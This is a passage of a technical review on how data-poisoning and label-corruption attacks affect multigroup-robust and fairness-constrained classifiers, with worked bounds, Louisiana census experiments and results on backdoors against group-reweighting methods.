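Let |𝒫| be the number of models that the original learner could output and |𝒞| the number of groups. Each correction picks a group and a direction, so there are at most 2|𝒞| possible corrections in each round. After at most 1/ε² rounds, the algorithm can have reached about

|𝒫| · (2|𝒞|)^(1/ε²)

different predictors. The earlier uniform-convergence bound for a finite set of predictors then gives the condition

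n ≥ log( |𝒫| · (2|𝒞|)^(1/ε² + 1) / δ ) / (2ε²),

with natural logarithms. (The theorem on robustness prints the exponent as 1/ε² + 1/δ, which appears to be a misprint, since the lemma it relies on has the version above.)

With a million possible models, 100 groups and δ = 5%, the condition requires about 28,000 examples for ε = 0.1 and 430,000 for ε = 0.05. Halving ε multiplies the requirement by almost 16 because it doubles the precision needed and quadruples the number of corrections the algorithm might make. The slack in the robustness bound is (3 + m/n)ε. When the two files have equal size, this is 4ε, so the slack is 0.4 with 28,000 examples and 0.2 with 430,000.

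Learning from clean data is much cheaper as ε shrinks. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, study predictors that are both multiaccurate and calibrated over the whole population, which is more than Hu and colleagues require. For deterministic predictors, the number of examples needed is on the order of

log|𝒞|/ε² + (log|𝒞|)^(1/3)/ε^(8/3),

up to logarithmic factors. Halving ε multiplies this by a little over six at most. If the predictor may randomise, the second term improves to 1/ε^(5/2). The comparison is only a yardstick, because Lu and colleagues assume independent draws from one distribution, and their deterministic method can take exponential time. Part of the extra cost for Hu and colleagues comes from their proof, which counts every sequence of corrections an adversary might provoke. It is unclear how much of that cost a robust learner could avoid.

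### What the theorem certifies for Louisiana

Hu and colleagues tested the algorithm on Louisiana residents' answers to the 2018 American Community Survey. Each task is to predict a yes-or-no fact about a person.

| Task | Records | Features | Share with label 1 | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 20,667 | 47 | 33.2% | 71.0% | 23.5% | 2.0% |
| Employed | 43,589 | 69 | 41.4% | 67.5% | 26.6% | 1.8% |
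| Has public health insurance | 16,879 | 76 | 40.6% | 58.9% | 34.4% | 2.3% |

With the figures used above, the income file is too small even for ε = 0.1. If it were large enough, a slack of 0.4 would still not limit the average prediction for Black residents, which can contribute at most 0.235 to the overall average. For white residents, it would allow the average prediction to change by 56 percentage points. A million possible models is also a low estimate. A logistic regression with 47 weights, each stored as a 64-bit number, has about 2³⁰⁰⁸ possible settings, which raises the number of records required at ε = 0.1 to about 131,000.

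The general count is too high when the groups don't overlap, as with white men, white women, Black men and Black women. Corrections to one group then don't affect the others, and all corrections to a group go in the same direction. At ε = 0.025, each group can end up in at most 81 different states. Hu and colleagues also ran the algorithm from a uniform starting prediction instead of a trained model. If that prediction is fixed in advance, |𝒫| = 1, and by the same argument about 18,000 records are enough for these four groups. The slack is then 0.1. If the sexes are divided equally across races, white women make up about 35% of the income file, so their average could still change by 29 points, and the average for Black women could change by more than 80.

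The theorem is more informative about people already in the file than about new people, for whom the evidence has to come from experiments. For people in the file, a group's change is at most dist_C plus (1 + m/n)ε, whatever the file's size. With ε = 0.01 and files of equal size, corruption outside the group can move the average for Black residents in the income file by at most 8.5 points.

### Changing labels in one group

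Hu and colleagues trained five types of model: logistic regression, a decision tree, nearest neighbours, boosted trees (XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small trees) and a two-layer neural network. They corrupted the training data of one group defined by race and sex, applied the algorithm to the same corrupted data, and measured the models' errors on the other groups in separate test data.

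Preliminary tests with logistic regression changed labels from 0 to 1, from 1 to 0, or in both directions. Changing 0 to 1 among white men or white women greatly shifted other groups' predictions toward 1. Corrupting Black men's labels had much less effect, since the data include fewer Black men. The main experiments changed up to 70% of the 0 labels to 1 in one of the two white groups.

For the income task, the table shows how changing white men's labels affects white women. Each entry is the sum of prediction minus label over the white women in the test set, as a percentage of the size of the whole test set.

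| Method | No labels changed | 10% | 20% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| With label sanitisation | −0.17 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 1.04 | 1.62 |
| Robust logistic regression | 8.06 | 7.94 | 7.93 | 7.91 | 7.89 |
| With the post-processing algorithm | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The attack did not change the white women's records, so dist_C is 0 for them. Assuming they are 35% of the test set, ordinary logistic regression overestimated their chance of a high income by about 3.3 percentage points on average in the last column, compared with 0.8 points after post-processing. The harm is modest, considering that the attack falsified most of the negative labels in a group making up about a third of the data. On clean data, post-processing made the error slightly larger.

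Label sanitisation, which repairs suspicious labels using the labels of similar records, helped when few labels were false. When 70% were false, many of the similar records also had false labels, and sanitisation did worse than no defence.

The robust version of logistic regression, which limits the influence of outliers, overestimated white women's chances by about 23 points even without an attack. But its error changed by only 0.17 across the table, compared with 0.99 for ordinary logistic regression. Since the test labels stay the same, any change in this error equals the change in the average prediction, which multigroup robustness limits. So the method was fairly stable on this test but far from multiaccurate.

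In this experiment, the accuracy of post-processing stayed within one percentage point of that of ordinary logistic regression at every level of corruption. But accuracy was a poor measure of the attack, since for ordinary logistic regression it rose from 73% to 77% as more labels became false. Hu and colleagues used separate validation data to choose the threshold for turning predictions into yes-or-no answers, which can offset a general upward shift in the predictions.

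The pattern was similar on the income task with nearest neighbours and the neural network, and on the employment task. Post-processing even improved logistic regression's accuracy for Black men and women in some of the employment tests. On the insurance task, the attack noticeably harmed only logistic regression.

### Inserting records from outside the target group

The second attack adapts the subpopulation attack of Jagielski and colleagues, but the adversary may not insert records from the target group.

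1. Divide a separate set of records into clusters of similar people.
2. Find the clusters that contain enough members of the target group.
3. In those clusters, take the people from another group who have the label 0 and change their label to 1.
4. Add up to eight copies of each of these false records to the training set.

When the adversary targeted white women, using white men as the source of the false records, logistic regression's error on white women rose from 0.15 to 1.19, in the table's units. With post-processing, it stayed at 0.22 throughout. One or two copies of each record were enough to cause visible errors in logistic regression, nearest neighbours and the neural network. The attack also affected Black men and women, whom the adversary had not targeted.

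### Why trees needed little help

Decision trees and boosted trees were already nearly robust in all three tasks. For the decision tree, post-processing changed nothing at all.

Hu and colleagues explain this by the way trees use features. Race and sex were among the features, and the decision tree could grow to any depth, so it could split the data by group. After such a split, false records about white men no longer affect the predictions for white women. Logistic regression has one weight for each feature, so the same income-related weights apply to everyone, and changing one group's labels changes those weights for all groups.

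A decision tree of unlimited depth can also keep splitting until it fits nearly every training label. Its average prediction for each group then matches the group's average training label, so the algorithm has nothing to correct. The theorem gives no guarantee for such a tree on new people, because uniform convergence fails for learners that can memorise their labels. The tree's good results depend on the group features being available, and a shallow tree might not split on them.

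### What the tests leave out

Both attacks are simple. One changes labels at random within a group, and the other copies false records into clusters near the target. Neither uses knowledge of the post-processing algorithm, so an attack designed against it might do more damage. The experiments also don't test attacks that delete records, although the theorem covers deletions.

The main comparisons all concern groups whose records are uncorrupted, so they test whether damage spreads from one group to another, but not how closely the change in a corrupted group follows dist_C. Most results appear only as plots, so small differences between methods are hard to judge.

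The algorithm handles only binary labels, and it can protect only groups that the developer lists and can recognise in the data. Checking a few combinations of race and sex in every round is quick, but checking 3.5 billion overlapping groups, as in the example with 20 attributes, is impractical. A developer could use an auditor like Kim and colleagues' to search for groups with large errors, but the guarantee would not cover a group whose error the auditor missed.

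## Fairness constraints under corruption

Multigroup robustness sets a separate limit for each group. Many fairness rules instead compare groups with one another. Three of them are common.

- Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group.
- Equal opportunity requires the same approval rate among people with a positive label, such as applicants who would repay. This is called the true positive rate.
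- Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and also equal false positive rates, which are the approval rates among people who would default.

If a lender must treat two districts alike, an adversary who corrupts the records of one may force it to change its decisions in both. The adversary could then affect decisions about every applicant by corrupting only a small district's records.

### How far a measured rate can move

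The lender checks fairness on its file, so corrupted records can make a fair rule look unfair. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) bounds this effect for malicious noise, in which the adversary may replace only randomly selected records.

Take a fixed rule that approves a share p of a group, and let the group make up a share r of the population. After corruption at rate η, the group's genuine records make up (1 − η)r of the file. Let the adversary's records in the group make up a further share a, and let e be the part of a that the rule approves. The measured approval rate is then

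((1 − η)r·p + e) / ((1 − η)r + a),

which differs from p by

(e − a·p) / ((1 − η)r + a).

Since e lies between 0 and a, the numerator is at most a in size. The ratio a/((1 − η)r + a) grows with a, and a is at most η, so the measured rate moves by at most

η / ((1 − η)r + η).

With η = 1%, this is about 0.02 for a group that makes up half of the population and 0.34 for a group that makes up 2%. In a file of 10,000 records, the smaller group has about 198 genuine records left, and the adversary can add 100 false ones. A rule that rejects all the genuine applicants but approves the false ones appears to approve 100 of 298, or 34%. If the rule approves half of the genuine applicants, the apparent approval rate can move only half as much, from 50% to 67%.

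For equal opportunity, r is replaced by the share of the population that belongs to the group and has a positive label. If half of the small group would repay, that share is 1%, and the bound rises to 0.50.

### When a constraint helps the learner

An adversary who only flips labels cannot change a fixed rule's measured approval rate, because that rate does not depend on the recorded outcomes. Demographic parity can therefore protect a group. Suppose half of the applicants in each of two districts would repay, and their features reveal which half. The small district has 2% of applicants, and an adversary relabels 60% of its repaid loans as defaults, which is 0.6% of the file. A learner that sets a separate rule for each district would refuse everyone in the small one. Demographic parity requires it to approve the same share there as in the large district, where the records are correct. It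 makes the fewest errors on the recorded data by approving the applicants whose features still match some repaid loans, and these are the applicants who would repay.

Blum and colleagues cite earlier work by Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl on how fairness constraints can help a learner recover from biased data when the bias is less harmful than what a worst-case adversary would introduce.

Parity also protects against changes in the mix of groups. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) show that parity is equivalent to a kind of stability under such changes. If a rule approves 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall approval rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from nobody to the whole population. The overall rate stays constant exactly when the two groups' rates are equal. This result does not cover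 a learner that retrains on the altered data, because it assumes a fixed rule.

### Learners that must choose from the class

The outlook is worse when the adversary can replace whole records. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) proves that for some hypothesis classes, no learner that returns a rule from the class can avoid extra error and extra unfairness, however much data it has. The proof uses four kinds of applicant, adapted here to lending.

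Nearly everyone in the large district repays and nearly everyone in the small one defaults. The only exceptions are two rare occupations, teachers and drivers. Either the teachers all live in the small district and repay while the drivers live in the large one and default, or the two occupations are swapped. Both rules in the class approve the typical applicant from the large district and refuse the typical one from the small district, but one approves teachers and refuses drivers, and the other does the opposite.

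The adversary uses its records to imitate the possibility that is false. If each occupation makes up half of η/(1 − η) of the population, the genuine and false records balance and the file looks the same in both cases. The learner therefore picks the wrong rule at least half of the time in one of them. That rule's error is higher by η/(1 − η), and its gap in approval rates is higher by

η / (2r(1 − r)(1 − η)),

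where r is the share of the small district. With η = 1% and r = 2%, the error rises by only one percentage point, but the gap rises from 74 points to 100. The wrong rule approves everyone in the large district and refuses everyone in the small one. If the districts were equally large, the gap would rise by two points.

Konstantinov and Lampert also show that the adversary can increase unfairness without reducing accuracy. In that construction, the gap grows by η/(2r), or 25 points with the same numbers, while the learner's rule is as accurate as any in the class, so a developer who monitors only accuracy would not notice the increase.

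Learners that look for low error and a small fairness gap on the corrupted data match these lower bounds up to constant factors, but the constants are large. For two equal groups and η = 1%, the guarantee with unlimited data allows 6 points of extra error and 45 points of extra unfairness, compared with lower bounds of 1 and 2 points. The guarantee also assumes that one rule in the class has both the lowest error and the least unfairness. For a group that makes up 2% of the data, the fairness guarantee allows any amount of unfairness.

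Blum and colleagues describe this work as showing a constant loss of accuracy, but the theorem gives a loss of order η. The loss can be constant if the learner must satisfy the constraint exactly on the corrupted file. Suppose the class contains only the correct rule, which approves half of each district, and a rule that approves everyone. One false record can make the correct rule's measured approval rates differ slightly between districts. Then only the rule that approves everyone satisfies the constraint, and its error is 50%.

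### What randomisation repairs

Blum and colleagues avoid this by letting the learner randomise. For each group, the learner may take a rule h from the class and, with probability p, replace h's decision with a random decision that approves with probability q. They assume that some rule in the class satisfies the constraint on clean data and that data are unlimited.

For demographic parity, randomisation can cancel the adversary's effect on each group's measured approval rate. In the file of 10,000, the correct rule approved half of the small district's genuine applicants, but its measured rate there rose to 67%. Refusing a random quarter of the applicants it would approve there brings the measured rate back to 50%.

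This correction changes decisions for at most η/(1 − η) of the population per group. A smaller group may need a larger correction, but it affects fewer people. With two groups and η = 1%, the total is at most about 2% of the population. The learner doesn't know the correct rule or the original rates, so it picks the rule with the lowest error on the corrupted file among those that look fair. For any rule, the errors on the file and in the population differ by at most η, so this choice adds at most 2η to the loss. The total loss is therefore of order η, as it would be without a fairness constraint.

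However, the repaired rule is fair only on the corrupted file. In the example, it approves 37% of the small district's real applicants and 50% of the large district's. The small-district borrowers it wrongly refuses are only 0.25% of all applicants, but they are a quarter of that district's good borrowers. Konstantinov and Lampert measure fairness on the true population, so the theorem of Blum and colleagues counters their result on accuracy but does not remove most of the harm to small groups.

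### Equal opportunity and equalised odds

Matching true positive rates is harder. Suppose η = 1%, a small district has 10% of applicants, and half of each district would repay. The adversary adds records that have the features of the small district's defaulters but are falsely labeled as repaid. These make up about 17% of the district's recorded repayments, so a perfect rule appears to approve only 83% of its good borrowers, compared with 100% in the large district.

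The lender can raise the small district's rate to 100% only by approving all its defaulters, who are 5% of all applicants. Alternatively, it can refuse 17% of the large district's good borrowers, which means refusing 7.6% of all applicants. A mixture of the two also leads to wrong decisions on at least 5% of applicants, five times the corruption rate.

In general, changing decisions only in the small group reduces accuracy by at most the group's share, r. Changing them in the large group reduces accuracy by an amount on the order of η/r, because the adversary can move the small group's rate by that much. The learner can choose whichever change loses less accuracy, so the adversary does most harm when the two losses are about equal, at r = √η. Blum and colleagues prove that the loss is of order √η and that no learner can do better, even with randomisation.

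Equalised odds can increase error far more. If a district has at most a share η of applicants, the adversary can add a copy of each of the district's records with the opposite label, the same attack that defeats local learners. Good and bad borrowers in the district now look identical, so any rule approves both at the same rate. Equalised odds then forces the lender to approve both groups at the same rate in the large district too. If half the applicants in the large district would repay, the error there is 50%, even though every genuine record from it is correct.

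Under equal opportunity, the lender could escape this attack by approving everyone in the small district, which would misclassify about half a percent of applicants. But approving everyone also raises the small district's false positive rate to 100%, and equalised odds would require the large district to match it. Allowing each rate to differ by up to 10 percentage points between districts helps only a little, because the error in the large district is still at least 40%. The lender could exempt districts too small to measure reliably, but the constraint would then give them no protection.

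| Requirement | Order of the worst accuracy loss |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | η |
| Calibration within each group | η |
| Equal opportunity | √η |
| Equalised odds | constant |
| Predictive parity (approved applicants repay at the same rate in each group) | constant |

Requiring calibration reduces accuracy only a little under corruption, because calibration does not compare groups. If corruption changes the repayment rate among people in one group who receive a given prediction, the learner can adjust that group's predictions without changing those for other groups. Multiaccuracy has the same advantage.

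Equalised odds can fail without an adversary. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) compares two kinds of random noise with the same average rate. Suppose a decision rule sees only a reported label, which is wrong for 10% of people in each of two equally sized groups. Following the report gives both groups the same true and false positive rates. If the report is instead always right for one group and wrong for 20% of the other, it is still wrong for 10% of people overall. But any rule that uses the report now has different true and false positive rates in the two groups, so equalised odds requires the rule to ignore it. A rule that could also see group membership could do better by adding errors to the accurate group until its rates match the other group's.

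### When the adversary changes group membership

Group membership can also be wrong, because people misreport it or a developer infers it from other data. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021), in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, study an adversary who sees the whole sample, chooses any share η of the records and changes only the group recorded in them. They measure fairness by a ratio, such as the lowest group approval rate divided by the highest.

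Such a ratio is fragile when a rule approves very few people in some group, because adding or removing a few records can change that group's approval rate by a large factor. Celis and colleagues therefore restrict the learner to rules that approve enough members of every group in the recorded data. They also relax the required ratio slightly so that the best fair rule still qualifies. The learner then picks the qualifying rule with the fewest errors.

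Let λ be a known lower bound on the share of the population that both belongs to a given group and gets approved by the best fair rule. With enough data, the learner's error is at most about 2η above that rule's, and its ratio falls short of the target τ by at most about

8ητ / (λ − 2η).

If the smallest group has 20% of applicants and the best fair rule approves half of them, λ is 10%. With a target ratio of 0.8 and η = 0.1%, the learner guarantees a ratio of about 0.73. With η = 1%, the permitted shortfall is 0.8, which equals the target, so the learner guarantees nothing about the ratio.

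Some dependence on λ is unavoidable. If groups can be arbitrarily small, no learner can guarantee both an excess error below 50% and a ratio above 0.5 when the target is 0.8, for any η above zero and any reasonably rich class. Celis and colleagues also prove that no learner can guarantee an excess error below η, and that the η/λ term is optimal up to a constant unless the learner accepts a much larger error. Their guarantee extends to nasty noise.

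### Attacks and defences in practice

*Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes an attack that inserts crafted examples to widen the gaps in demographic parity and equalised odds with little loss of accuracy. The attack does not require a model with gradients.

A defence called *Fairis* (2026) addresses similar attacks in federated learning, where several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. It reduces the influence of participants whose updates increase unfairness. Tests on credit data, with one attacker among three participants, gave mixed results. On German records, the fairness gap for the honest participants was 0.364 with Fairis and 0.390 with plain averaging. A rival method reached 0.333, but only by reducing the attacker's weight almost to zero. On Taiwanese records, Fairis cut the attacker's weight by 77%, but the gap was between 0.41 and 0.54 under every method.

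### Extra weight for small groups

Methods that give rare groups extra weight, such as Just Train Twice, can also give extra weight to poisoned examples. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues isolated this effect by running each method in three versions: one unmodified, one that never gave poison extra weight, and one that always did. With Just Train Twice, the backdoor on celebrity photographs succeeded 97.7% of the time against both the unmodified version and the version that always gave poison extra weight. Just Train Twice's method for finding neglected groups therefore helped the attacker about as much as it could.

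The pattern was similar for GEORGE, which looks for neglected groups by clustering the model's internal representations. On bird photographs, a backdoor succeeded 15.8% of the time against the unmodified method and 0.4% when the researchers kept the poison from getting extra weight. The evidence is weaker for a clean-label attack on individual photographs, because its success rates of 20% and 13.3% correspond to three and two successes in 15 attempts.

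A subpopulation attack on the celebrity photographs shows what a developer gains and loses by using Just Train Twice.

| Poison in the training set | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, Just Train Twice | Target group's relative loss of accuracy, ordinary training | Target group's relative loss of accuracy, Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 41.1% | 83.3% | 0.1% | 6.3% |
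| 1% | 45.0% | 77.9% | 0.1% | 14.1% |
| 2% | 45.6% | 48.2% | 0.3% | 46.8% |

When little of the training data is poisoned, the method is still worth using if the developer cares most about the worst-off group. When 2% is poisoned, almost all of the benefit is gone and the target group loses nearly half its accuracy.

Giving the selected examples less extra weight did not reliably help. On bird photographs, reducing the number of copies of each selected example from 100 to 20 raised a backdoor's success rate from 20.4% to 66.6%. The attacker also does not need to know about the groups. When the poison came from a whole class of celebrity photographs instead of a chosen group, the backdoor still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

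Defences that delete suspected poison can also delete genuine examples from rare groups, as EPIc did. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues combined such a defence with a method that gives small groups extra weight. When the defence was strict enough to stop the attack, it left too few genuine examples from the small groups for the extra weight to help, and loosening it enough to keep those examples also left enough poison for the attack to succeed.
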